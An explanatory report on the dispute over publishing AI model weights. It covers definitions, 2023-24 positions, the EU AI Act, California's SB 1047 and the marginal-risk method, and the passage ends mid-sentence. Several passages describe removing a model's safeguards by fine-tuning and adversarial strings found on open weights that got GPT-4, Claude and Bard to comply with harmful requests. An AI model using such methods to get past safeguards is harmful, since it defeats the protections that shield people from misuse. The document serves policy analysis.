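# Values and marginal-risk evidence in the dispute over releasing AI model weights

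## What is an open-weight model, and what is the dispute about?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training. Llama 4 from the American company Meta and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT-5, stays on computers that its developer or a partner controls, and people use it over the internet. Since 2019, developers, researchers, governments and campaigners have argued over whether companies should publish the weights of their most capable models. Supporters want wide access, independent research, privacy and a check on the power of a few firms. Opponents worry that criminals or hostile states will use the models, and that nobody can take a model back after release.

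### Weights

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer, through a long series of calculations. The weights are the numbers that determine what those calculations produce. Training adjusts them over a very large number of examples to bring the outputs closer to what the developer wants. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI* (2026).

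The weights are most of what a developer pays for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone with the weights, the much shorter code for running them and enough hardware can run the model without paying that cost. In a 2024 report on published weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) found that customising an existing model takes far less knowledge, money and computing power than training one from scratch, and expected the difference to grow.

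### Open-weight, open-source and closed

Most downloadable models are not open source by the usual standard, though people often call them that. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software, also has one for AI. It requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also provide the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

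Most companies that publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, and some attach conditions to use. Meta, for example, releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence, with code for running them but not for training them. Withholding the data limits research, because a scientist with only the weights can test whether a model is biased but needs the training data to find out how the bias got there.

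The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes seven levels of access to AI models, from fully closed to fully open. At the first level, outsiders cannot use the model. At the second, people can use it through one application. At the third, other software can call it through an API (a connection for programs), and at the fourth, customers can also partly retrain it through the API. At the fifth, people can download the weights. The last two levels add the data and code, one with restrictions on use and the other without.

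Researchers nevertheless tend to divide this range in two. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call a model open if its weights are widely available and closed otherwise, whatever the licence says. They admit that this division is reductive, but argue that many of the risks people describe arise because the developer gives up exclusive control over the model's use, which happens when the weights become downloadable.

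### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Kapoor and colleagues identify five ways open models differ from closed ones: wider access, easier modification, the ability to run the model locally, no way to withdraw the model once released, and little or no monitoring. Later writers have largely kept this list. Each difference has benefits and drawbacks, and some are less absolute than they sound.

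**Access.** Once weights are public, the developer has little control over who gets them. Meta set conditions on who could have its first LLaMA model, but the weights leaked online in March 2023. Not everyone who has the weights can run the model, though. Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open-weight models run on a personal device and others need specialised hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.AI, concludes that the risk of misuse from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and adapting such models takes substantial computing power and skill. The same requirements limit who benefits. A small clinic or a poorly funded university cannot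 run a model with trillions of weights on its own machines, so it has to rent computing power or use a smaller model.

A hospital or bank that runs an open-weight model on its own computers does not have to send patient or customer data to anyone. The provider also cannot alter or retire the version that a user has built on, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts among the real benefits of open weights in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

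**Modification.** Users can train a published model further on their own examples, which is called fine-tuning. People use it to adapt models to languages and specialist tasks that the original developer neglected. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, meaning the training and filters that stop it from helping with harmful requests, and share the altered copy so that others don't have to repeat the work. Tse and colleagues add that people sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident when they adapt a model for harmless purposes.

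The NTIA notes that users also get around some of the safeguards on closed models, but the developer of a closed model, unlike the developer of an open-weight model, can detect this and repair the weakness. AISI reported that safeguards hardly hindered its 2026 cyber tests of two recent open-weight models. This finding covers only two models in one field, but it is what one would expect from most of the literature.

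The developer of a closed model can watch for suspicious activity, limit how much a customer uses, investigate abuse and close accounts. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable systems, lists these powers and notes that the developer loses all of them over every copy that someone downloads. Nobody outside can see a model running on a private machine, but some monitoring is still possible because many users of open-weight models rent them from hosting companies, which know what models their customers run and could cooperate with developers. The NTIA also expects legal requests to work better against large or heavily used models, since these are more likely to run in commercial data centres.

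A developer that publishes weights cannot withdraw them. In 2024 Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later, reportedly because they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media reported that several people had downloaded it by then and put it back online. Websites that host models can delete them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to casual misusers, though it does not stop determined ones. A developer can also publish a corrected version, but cannot make anyone switch to it.

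Tse and colleagues call this an asymmetry, because a company can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot close a model again once its weights are public. This gives a reason to wait when the danger is unclear, but people who would have benefited from the model go without it in the meantime.

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals to two closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for all its customers to comply. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported on 1 July that global access to Fable 5 had returned. No government could have recalled the models this way if their weights had already been on machines around the world. Someone worried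 about misuse can accurately describe this as a safety mechanism that worked, and someone worried about concentrated power can accurately describe it as customers in many countries losing a tool overnight because of a decision they had no part in.

### Empirical premises and value premises

Most people in the dispute would accept the description above, at least in outline, but they disagree about what follows from it. Tse and colleagues, whose two organisations include a publisher of open-weight models, say that the benefits of openness do not by themselves determine whether a company should release a particular model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but that this depends on the "risk tolerance" of whoever decides.

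An argument for or against a release needs both empirical and value premises, because empirical premises alone can't establish what a company should do. An empirical premise is a claim that measurement could show to be true or false, even if nobody has managed to measure it yet. Examples include claims about how many attacks a release would add to those that would happen anyway (its marginal risk), how much defenders would gain from it, and how soon someone else would publish a similar model. A value premise is a claim about what matters, how much it matters, who may decide, or who has to prove their case.

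The part of a disagreement that would end if both people agreed on all the numbers is empirical, and the part that would remain is about values.

Two invented speakers, Ines and Tom, disagree about whether a company should publish a capable model. Ines opposes it because she thinks the release would lead to about ten additional serious attacks on hospitals each year. She says she would publish if the true figure were close to zero. Tom thinks it is close to zero, but says he would publish even if Ines were right, because he believes a handful of companies should not decide who may use such a technology.

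If a study persuades both of them that the figure is close to zero, Ines changes sides and the dispute ends. If it persuades them that the figure is ten, Tom accepts the result but keeps his position, and they now disagree about how much harm is worth accepting to avoid concentrating control in a few hands. So their dispute is empirical if the harm is small and about values if it is large, and they cannot know which until someone measures it. Tom may well have a limit too. If he would change sides at a thousand attacks a year, he and Ines reason the same way but set different thresholds, which is still a difference of values.

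The study might also leave the figure anywhere between zero and ten. Ines might then say that whoever takes an irreversible step must first show that it is safe, while Tom might say that whoever wants to restrict a technology must first show that it is dangerous. They would reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence because they disagree about who carries the burden of proof. Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 that existing research on most kinds of misuse also did not clearly establish how much harm open models add. The NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify restricting a model might appear only after its release.

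Proposals that aim to get past ideology still have to assign the burden of proof. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), for instance, recommends basing release decisions on "demonstrated safety and contextual risk" rather than on ideology or precedent. Under that rule, the publisher would have to show that the model is safe. The same proposal would restrict models where there are credible threats of misuse, and those who want the restriction would seem to have to show the threat. A reader could accept every measurement involved and still want to know which of these rules decides a doubtful case.

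Statements in this dispute usually mix empirical premises with value judgments. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the greater risk at present is to innovation and liberty from government restrictions, not to security. Its claims that open models currently add little danger and that restrictions would slow innovation are empirical. It also makes a value judgment that a loss of liberty is a harm of the same order as a security failure and can outweigh one. Counting cyberattacks would test only the empirical claims.

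On the opposing side, Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) quotes Guillaume Princen, who heads Anthropic's international business, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". If that were literally true, no measurement could count against it. The definition does imply that the developer loses control of the copies, but whether the total risk is higher depends partly on what defenders do with the same openness. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, replied that people can also fix flaws that they can see. How often they do so is an empirical question, which Princen's claim leaves out.

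The test has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that both people are estimating the same quantity, and often they are not. Kapoor and colleagues trace much of the earlier quarrel over misuse to studies that examined different parts of the problem under different assumptions, so their findings could seem to conflict when they had measured different things. Second, the test relies on what people say would change their minds. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, argues that commercial interest drives much of the debate. He writes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while the chipmaker Nvidia gains when many firms train and run models. He includes academics such as himself, who depend on open models for their research, and discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind. Such interests do not make anyone's premises false, but they mean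 that a company may say it is waiting for better evidence and then keep its position when that evidence is available.

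## What did each side want to protect in 2023 and 2024?

In 2023 and 2024 neither side had much evidence, and the models people worried about most did not exist yet. Both relied on single incidents, comparisons with older technologies and forecasts. Their letters and statements are often clearer about what they feared losing than about how likely they thought the loss was.

### The case for restriction

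A leak brought the dispute to the US Congress. Meta had intended to share the weights of its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers. In June 2023, three months after the weights leaked, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The subcommittee's Democratic chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, signed the letter.

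Blumenthal and Hawley wanted to protect people from fraud, harassment and malware, and to have a company that would answer for its product and could correct it when someone abused it. They complained that Meta must have expected the model to spread and appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked what assessments the company had made, how it had vetted the researchers, whether it had considered offering access through an API instead, and whether it had any rule for when a model was too capable to publish. They did not ask Meta to stop publishing models. They agreed that outsiders with the full model can do research that a closed service does not allow, and that concentrating expertise in a few firms could stifle competition.

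The senators' evidence was thin. ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as a son who needs money, while LLaMA wrote it. People had used Stable Diffusion, a downloadable image generator, to make pornographic images of real people. But the senators also listed malware, phishing and financial fraud that people had produced with ChatGPT, a closed product. Their examples show that people misused both kinds of model, but not how much more misuse openness causes. They also seem to have misread the only percentage they gave. They wrote that pornographic deepfakes feature women 96% of the time, but the headline of the article they cited gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. They were more careful when comparing open and closed models, claiming only that developers could control closed models better "at this stage".

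Open-source advocates took the letter as a threat all the same, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*.

Later that year Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made a more systematic argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Seger worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation. She and her colleagues accepted that openness had been good for most software and most AI so far, but argued that this would stop being true for some models "likely to be developed in the near future".

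Their argument has three premises. The first is that such models could help people cause extreme harm, for example by making biological weapons accessible to non-experts or aiding attacks on critical infrastructure. The second is that openness would help attackers more than defenders. When people find a flaw in ordinary software, someone usually fixes it and users install the fix. Seger and colleagues expected this to work less well for AI models, because flaws take longer to study, fixes are harder to make, nobody can ensure that users adopt them, and attackers can remove safeguards or train in new abilities. The third is that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in safer ways, such as releasing a model in steps or giving researchers and auditors special access. Seger and colleagues concluded that developers should not publish some models, at least at first, and that governments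 should enforce this where the stakes are high enough.

Seger and colleagues had little evidence for the first premise in 2023, and admitted that existing models were "arguably" not capable enough for the most extreme harms. They relied partly on Anthropic's biosecurity tests, which suggested that the effect of language models was probably small at the time but could become serious in two to three years. They recommended that developers assume the next generation could be dangerous. This recommendation is partly a forecast and partly a rule about who bears the burden of proof, and they defended the rule by pointing out that nobody can undo a release.

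The second premise is also an empirical claim, and one of Seger and colleagues' examples is ambiguous. Researchers had used the weights of open models, including Llama 2, to find strings of characters that made a model comply with harmful requests, and the same strings worked on GPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard. Seger and colleagues took this to mean that publishing one model can expose weaknesses in others. A supporter of openness could reply that the weaknesses were already there and that researchers needed open weights to find them.

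Whether the third premise holds depends on which benefit a person cares about. A scientist who wants to study a model might do about as well with special access as with a download. Special access does much less for someone who wants to stop depending on the company, since the company can withdraw it.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio gave the case for restriction much of its public credibility. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks. LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued for openness. Hinton and Bengio both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it does not mention open models, and someone could sign it while favouring either policy. Hinton compared publishing the largest models to letting people buy nuclear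 weapons at RadioShack, an American chain of electronics shops. The comparison assumes the point in dispute, because few people would defend publishing a model they agreed was that dangerous. Bengio put more emphasis on who decides. He accepted that open source had served science well, but argued that a company should not decide alone whether to publish a model that could do serious damage, an objection that measuring the damage would not settle.

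### The alliance for openness

The other side's best-known statement, the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, appeared on 31 October 2023, the day before the first international AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, hosted it, and more than 1,800 people signed it. They acknowledged that people can abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary ones, and that public access and scrutiny had repeatedly made technology safer. They called the idea that tight proprietary control was the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power.

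Seger and colleagues had not argued that proprietary control was the only protection, and the signatories did not commit to publishing every model, whatever it could do. A person could have agreed with most of both documents. The signatories wrote that they had different and sometimes divergent views on how to manage and release open-source AI.

Two of the signatories, LeCun and Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta, which had the largest commercial stake. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, it had already collected a supporting statement from executives, investors and academics, who said that open innovation gave everyone a stake in AI. In an essay a year later, Zuckerberg openly gave Meta's business reasons, saying that it did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's platform as it had depended on Apple's. He also argued that open models would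 spread power more evenly and be safer, and that judging harm should start with whether a model helped more than a quick internet search.

Others in the alliance disputed Meta's use of the word "open". According to Seger and colleagues, the Llama 2 licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred everyone from training other language models on its outputs. The Open Source Initiative had criticised Meta for calling such a model open source. The Initiative's director, Stefano Maffulli, signed the Mozilla statement alongside Meta's researchers.

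**Antitrust.** Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer-protection agency, supported open weights because they could weaken the largest firms. In July 2024, two days after Zuckerberg's essay, Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, told start-up founders that open-weight models could save them the cost of training their own and protect them from sudden price rises by owners of closed models. But she warned of firms that use openness to attract developers and then close their systems once users depend on them, citing Meta's treatment of outside developers on Facebook, over which the FTC was suing the company. She also said that restrictive licences could defeat the purpose of openness, and that people were already using open models to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others without consent.

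The FTC did not hold Khan's position for long. Gizmodo's *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI* later reported that the agency had removed her staff's 2024 post on open-weight models from its website.

**Start-up commerce.** One signatory, Anjney Midha, was from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had written in June 2023 that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers. Khan shared Andreessen's interest in start-ups but wanted an active regulator. Mozilla also disagreed with Andreessen. In a statement to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, a series of meetings between senators and outside experts, it called for binding rules with privacy, openness and transparency as their core principles.

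**Science.** Two of the signatories, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron, were from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that publishes training data and code as well as weights. Seger and colleagues used EleutherAI's GPT-J as their example of a fully open model. By that standard, Llama was at best a partial success, because it was released without its training data.

**Free expression and civil liberties.** One signatory, Corynne McSherry, was from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had argued in American courts in the 1990s that computer code is speech. If publishing weights is also speech, a government has to justify restricting it, however uncertain the danger is. The Center for Democracy and Technology, another civil-liberties group, was more cautious. In a joint letter with Mozilla (2024) that March, it urged the White House and Congress to use "great caution" in regulating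 the publication of open models, but did not reject AI regulation in general. The Open Technology Institute's *NTIA's Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models' Importance to America's Economy* (2024) welcomed the NTIA's July 2024 report, which recommended monitoring the risks of open models. The institute's concern was fair access to technology.

**National sovereignty.** The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, and his Taiwanese counterpart, Audrey Tang, signed. So did Arthur Mensch and Cédric O from Mistral, a French company that publishes weights. France wanted AI that did not depend on American firms. Zuckerberg, by contrast, presented open models as a way for the United States and its allies to keep their lead over China.

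JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote in March 2024 that one of the biggest risks of AI was that partisans would use it to spread left-wing bias, and that open source was the solution. Joy Buolamwini, a signatory known for exposing racial and gender bias in facial recognition, had a quite different idea of bias. But she and Vance could agree that a few companies should not decide in private what these systems produce. Gizmodo noted that Vance was also among the Republicans who praised Khan.

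The alliance opposed licensing or norms that would leave advanced AI to a few closed developers, but its members did not agree on how dangerous a model would have to be before someone should withhold it.

### Which claims could someone have tested?

The senators' claim that openness makes abuse worse was testable in principle, but counting cases would not have been enough. OpenAI could find abuse in its own records, while nobody kept comparable records for copies of LLaMA on private computers, so a simple count would have made open models look safer than they were. A fair comparison would have needed another source, such as police reports or the code and messages that criminals left behind, and an estimate of how many people used each model.

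The two sides disagreed more directly about scrutiny. The Mozilla signatories said that access made technology safer, and Seger and colleagues said that this would not hold for capable models. Neither document contains figures on how often outsiders found flaws in open models, how often developers then fixed them, or how many people kept using the old version, though all of these could have been measured. The signatories appealed to the record of earlier technologies, which is reasonable evidence for software but weaker evidence for models that nobody can patch remotely.

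Khan's claim about competition was also testable, because economists could compare prices, new companies and investment in markets with and without good open models. Her warning about firms that begin open and later close was a forecast that Meta's conduct would eventually test. Anthropic's estimate for biology was also a forecast, which could be checked after two to three years.

Claims about dangers that nobody has thought of are much harder to test. Mozilla objected to using such "unknown unknown" security risks to argue for limiting access to models. The objection has force, because a model could pass every proposed test and a critic could still say that the danger lay elsewhere. But unforeseen dangers do occur, and Seger and colleagues pointed out that people had discovered some abilities of models only after release. How much caution this justifies when release is irreversible is a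 question of values, though a record of past surprises would help to answer it.

Several of the reasons people joined the dispute were not predictions. A study of cyberattacks or pathogens could not answer whether publishing weights is a form of speech, whether a government or a company should have the final decision, or whether dependence on a few firms is bad even when they behave well.

### The AI Act's exemptions for open models

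Lawmakers had to write rules before anyone had run the tests. While the European Union negotiated its AI Act in 2023, open-source groups lobbied for lighter duties. In July, EleutherAI, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons and others jointly asked for rules proportionate to what open developers could carry out. In November, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Negotiators reached a compromise in December, and the Act entered into force in August 2024.

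The Act places duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, including large language models. They must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from both duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. The exemption makes sense because anyone who wants to build on the model can already examine it. Open developers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data, because the weights reveal little about either.

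The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training used more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not forbid these developers from publishing the weights.

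Both sides got something. Small open developers and academic groups escaped most of the paperwork, and the largest open models received the same scrutiny as closed ones. Meta benefited less than might be expected from its signatures. Its licence terms fitted badly with the requirement for a free and open-source licence, and its largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations to train, well above the threshold. The threshold was a judgment made without much evidence. It is based on how much computing a developer used, which is easy to check and serves as a sign of how dangerous the model might be.

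### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and the state Senate passed it by 32 votes to 1. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) analysed the bill that June and proposed amendments. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations and more than $100 million of computing to train, which the committee put at roughly ten times the computing used for any model existing at the time. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, assess the model before release, and withhold it if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

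The bill's opponents included developers of both open and closed models. According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google and OpenAI, which kept their best models closed, opposed it along with Meta, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support. Hinton and Bengio backed it. One of its three sponsors was Economic Security California Action, and the bill would have created a public computing cluster, CalCompute, so that start-ups, researchers and community groups could help develop large models. Its supporters therefore shared some of the alliance's concern about concentration but proposed a different remedy.

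Many open-source developers feared the "kill switch" in SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business association, argued that this would impede anyone who wanted to publish weights. The committee amended the definition of shutdown to cover only copies that the developer controlled, and said that the open-source community could "rest easy". The later text, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), kept that limit. The amendment seems to have answered this objection.

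The Chamber's other objection was harder to answer. It argued that users who intend harm should be liable, not developers who could neither foresee nor block every use. A year earlier, Blumenthal and Hawley had taken the opposite view and blamed Meta for abuse they thought it should have anticipated. The two sides would still disagree about who is responsible even if they knew exactly how much abuse to expect.

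The bill made the original developer responsible for many modified copies as well. Under the committee's draft, a copy remained the developer's responsibility even if someone else had retrained it with up to 3 × 10^25 calculations, almost a third of the amount needed to bring a new model under the bill. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across that range. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures that the committee cited, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI's guidance suggested that retraining on roughly 200,000 tokens, about 65 million times less text, could begin to change a model's behaviour. To address this, the committee let a new state body adjust the threshold from 2027.

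The later text softened the duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", but developers still had to consider modified copies before release. A closed developer could point to its filters and its power to close accounts. The developer of an open-weight model would have had to argue that the model was not dangerous even after someone removed its safeguards, or that nobody could remove them cheaply. Supporters of the bill could fairly say that a publisher ought to answer this question, and opponents could fairly say that open models would fail this standard sooner than closed ones of the same ability.

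Some opponents overstated what the bill would do. TechFreedom's *FTC Open Meeting August 1 2024* (2024), a submission from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, claimed that the bill would create a state agency to license open-weight models. The committee had denied that the bill set up a licensing system. The claim had some basis, because the committee's draft required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. But the requirement applied equally to closed models, and the auditor would have been private. The later text replaced the certificate with yearly audits. According to Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, it also dropped the proposed agency and kept a board with at least one seat for the open-source community.

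TechFreedom also feared for well-meaning entrepreneurs whose models others misuse. Very few entrepreneurs could spend $100 million on training one model, so the bill posed little direct threat to start-ups. An indirect threat was more plausible, because many start-ups built on weights that Meta gave away, and Meta might have stopped releasing them. That depended on Meta's plans, and nobody outside the company could check what the bill's opponents said about them.

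Legislators also argued over a clause about how much a model adds to the harm people could do without it. The version before the committee counted only harms that would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The committee thought this excluded too much, because a robot that stabbed people might escape the law on the grounds that its maker could have used a knife. It narrowed the exclusion to harms that result from information already available to the public, but acknowledged that this was also flawed, since the information might have come from another advanced AI. To fix this, the later text excluded only harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably obtain from sources other than a covered model.

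Because of this change, if two companies had published equally capable open models covered by SB 1047, neither could have defended its release by saying that anyone could get the same information from the other's model. The legislators had chosen to compare each release with a world without such models, while a publisher would have preferred a comparison with the world as it was. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, on the bill that followed SB 1047, describes a similar rule that excludes information from any other foundation model.

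Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous or more so, and that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

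The alliance for openness got the result it wanted, but Newsom did not adopt its reasons. He did not mention open models in his message, and his point about small models would, if anything, support a wider law covering many more open-model developers. His demand for evidence favoured neither side in principle, but in practice it favoured those who wanted no law yet, because there were still few studies that might have met it.

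## What is marginal risk, and how is it estimated?

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what would happen without it. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for estimating marginal risk, adapted from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system, how, and what defences they would face.

An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics. Someone who considers only this fact will think the model is dangerous, while someone who notices that the same information is already on the internet will think the model adds little risk. Both are right about the facts, but marginal risk depends on comparing the model with what is already available.

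### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two kinds of misuse in full. One of them, making sexual images of real people without their consent, illustrates each step.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it and the means they have. Here they are mostly individuals and online groups who target people they know or public figures.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm that happens without open models. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and users of one bot on the messaging service Telegram, which relied on older and cruder AI, had made more than 100,000.
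3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across several of them. The software for making them, however, ran on ordinary computers and had already spread widely.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Open image generators did add something, because users could train them on photographs of a particular person and share the result with people who had no technical skill. Closed developers can block such requests. There were also documented victims.
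5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. The models run on a laptop or even a phone, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Platforms and police can still act against models that someone has tailored for this purpose, and against the images.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One is that abusers can move to small or encrypted platforms. Better safeguards on future models would also not help much, because the old models remain available.

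They concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk of this abuse and that defending against it would be hard.

The result was different for the other case, software that searches for security flaws automatically. Attackers already had free tools for this, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had succeeded with open models. A closed model was not clearly safer, because defenders also ask models to find flaws, and a developer who watches the requests cannot easily tell which ones are malicious. When Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same faulty code, both found the fault. They judged the marginal risk to be low, but assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, would invest in using them, and would not be put at a dramatic disadvantage as models improved. Citing the 2024 finding today requires checking whether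 those assumptions still hold.

### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and judged whether that study covered each step clearly, partly or not at all.

| Misuse | Threat | Existing risk | Existing defences | Added risk | New defences | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted phishing emails | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | absent |
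| Cyberattacks (malware) | partial | absent | partial | absent | partial | absent |
| Disinformation | clear | partial | absent | absent | partial | clear |
| Biological weapons | clear | absent | partial | absent | absent | absent |
| Voice-cloning scams | clear | partial | partial | partial | partial | clear |
| Sexual images without consent | clear | partial | absent | partial | partial | absent |
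| Child sexual abuse material | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |

Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff published the complete study in 2023. As a baseline, they found that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the child abuse material on the forums they examined. They showed that most of the computer-generated material came from versions of Stable Diffusion, and that people had switched off its watermarking. They also explained how a surge of such images would burden moderators and the police who search for real victims.

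Other researchers stopped at an earlier step in estimating marginal risk. Hazell showed in 2023 that language models can write personalised phishing emails, but did not analyse whether those emails would get past email filters. Musser found that models make propaganda cheaper to write. Kapoor and colleagues replied that spreading propaganda probably costs more than writing it, so cheaper writing may change little. Gopal and colleagues, who studied pandemic pathogens, did not compare the model with the internet or with closed models whose safeguards had been bypassed. Seger and colleagues, who examined malware in a 2023 paper, did not say who the attackers would be or how common such attacks already were.

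For phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons, Kapoor and colleagues judged that the study they chose in each field did not demonstrate added risk, which is different from finding that there was none. They also stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. Their scores are judgments about one study in each field, and at least four of the co-authors (Biderman, Maffulli, Pineau and Skowron) had signed the Mozilla statement in favour of openness. But they published a reason for every score, so critics can check the scores, and their clearest findings of added risk counted against open models.

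### The formula and an invented example

Kapoor and colleagues did not write their method as a formula, but the quantity they describe has a simple one:

**Added harm = the sum, over all threats, of (P₁ − P₀) × H**

P₁ is the probability that the harmful event happens in a given period if the developer publishes the weights, P₀ is the probability if it does not, and H is the size of the harm. Each identified threat adds a term to the sum. Existing risks and defences determine P₀, while evidence of added risk and the likely response of defenders determine P₁. Each number is given as a range to show its uncertainty.

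Suppose a company is deciding whether to publish a model. In the baseline, the company offers the model only through its own monitored service, and every model that people can already download stays available. All the numbers below are invented.

| Event within one year | P₀ | P₁ | H | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware shuts a major port | 20% | 23% | $200 million | $6 million |
| A phishing campaign empties thousands of bank accounts | 90% | 92% | $50 million | $1 million |
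| Someone starts an epidemic with an engineered pathogen | 0.010% | 0.012% | $500 billion | $10 million |

The release adds $17 million of expected harm, raising the total for these events from $135 million to $152 million. A campaigner who quoted the $152 million would be including harm that is expected whether or not the company releases the model.

The epidemic contributes more than the other two events together, although its probability rises by only 2 in 100,000. No study could detect so small a change. The total would be $7 million if the true increase were zero and $57 million if it were 10 in 100,000. The estimate therefore depends mostly on this increase, which is the hardest number to measure.

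Defensive use of the published model can make a term negative. If port operators used it to find and fix their own weaknesses, and the chance of a shutdown fell to 19%, the shutdown row would become minus $2 million and the total would become $9 million.

The formula assumes that a release changes how likely an event is but not how bad. If the release also makes the event worse, the marginal risk is the difference in expected harm, P₁ × H₁ − P₀ × H₀. For crimes that happen every day, the expected number of incidents is more useful than a probability. The formula also counts any threat that nobody has listed as zero, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method does not cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also said that the method is not enough by itself to decide whether to release a model, because it leaves out the benefits of a release and the downsides of holding a model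 back.

### The NTIA's recommendation to monitor

In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden directed the US Commerce Department to report on models with widely available weights. The NTIA, part of the department, invited public comments and received 332. On 30 July 2024 it published its findings as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The agency adopted marginal risk as its main test, quoted the definition by Kapoor and colleagues, and reported that commenters generally agreed with the approach.

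The NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions:

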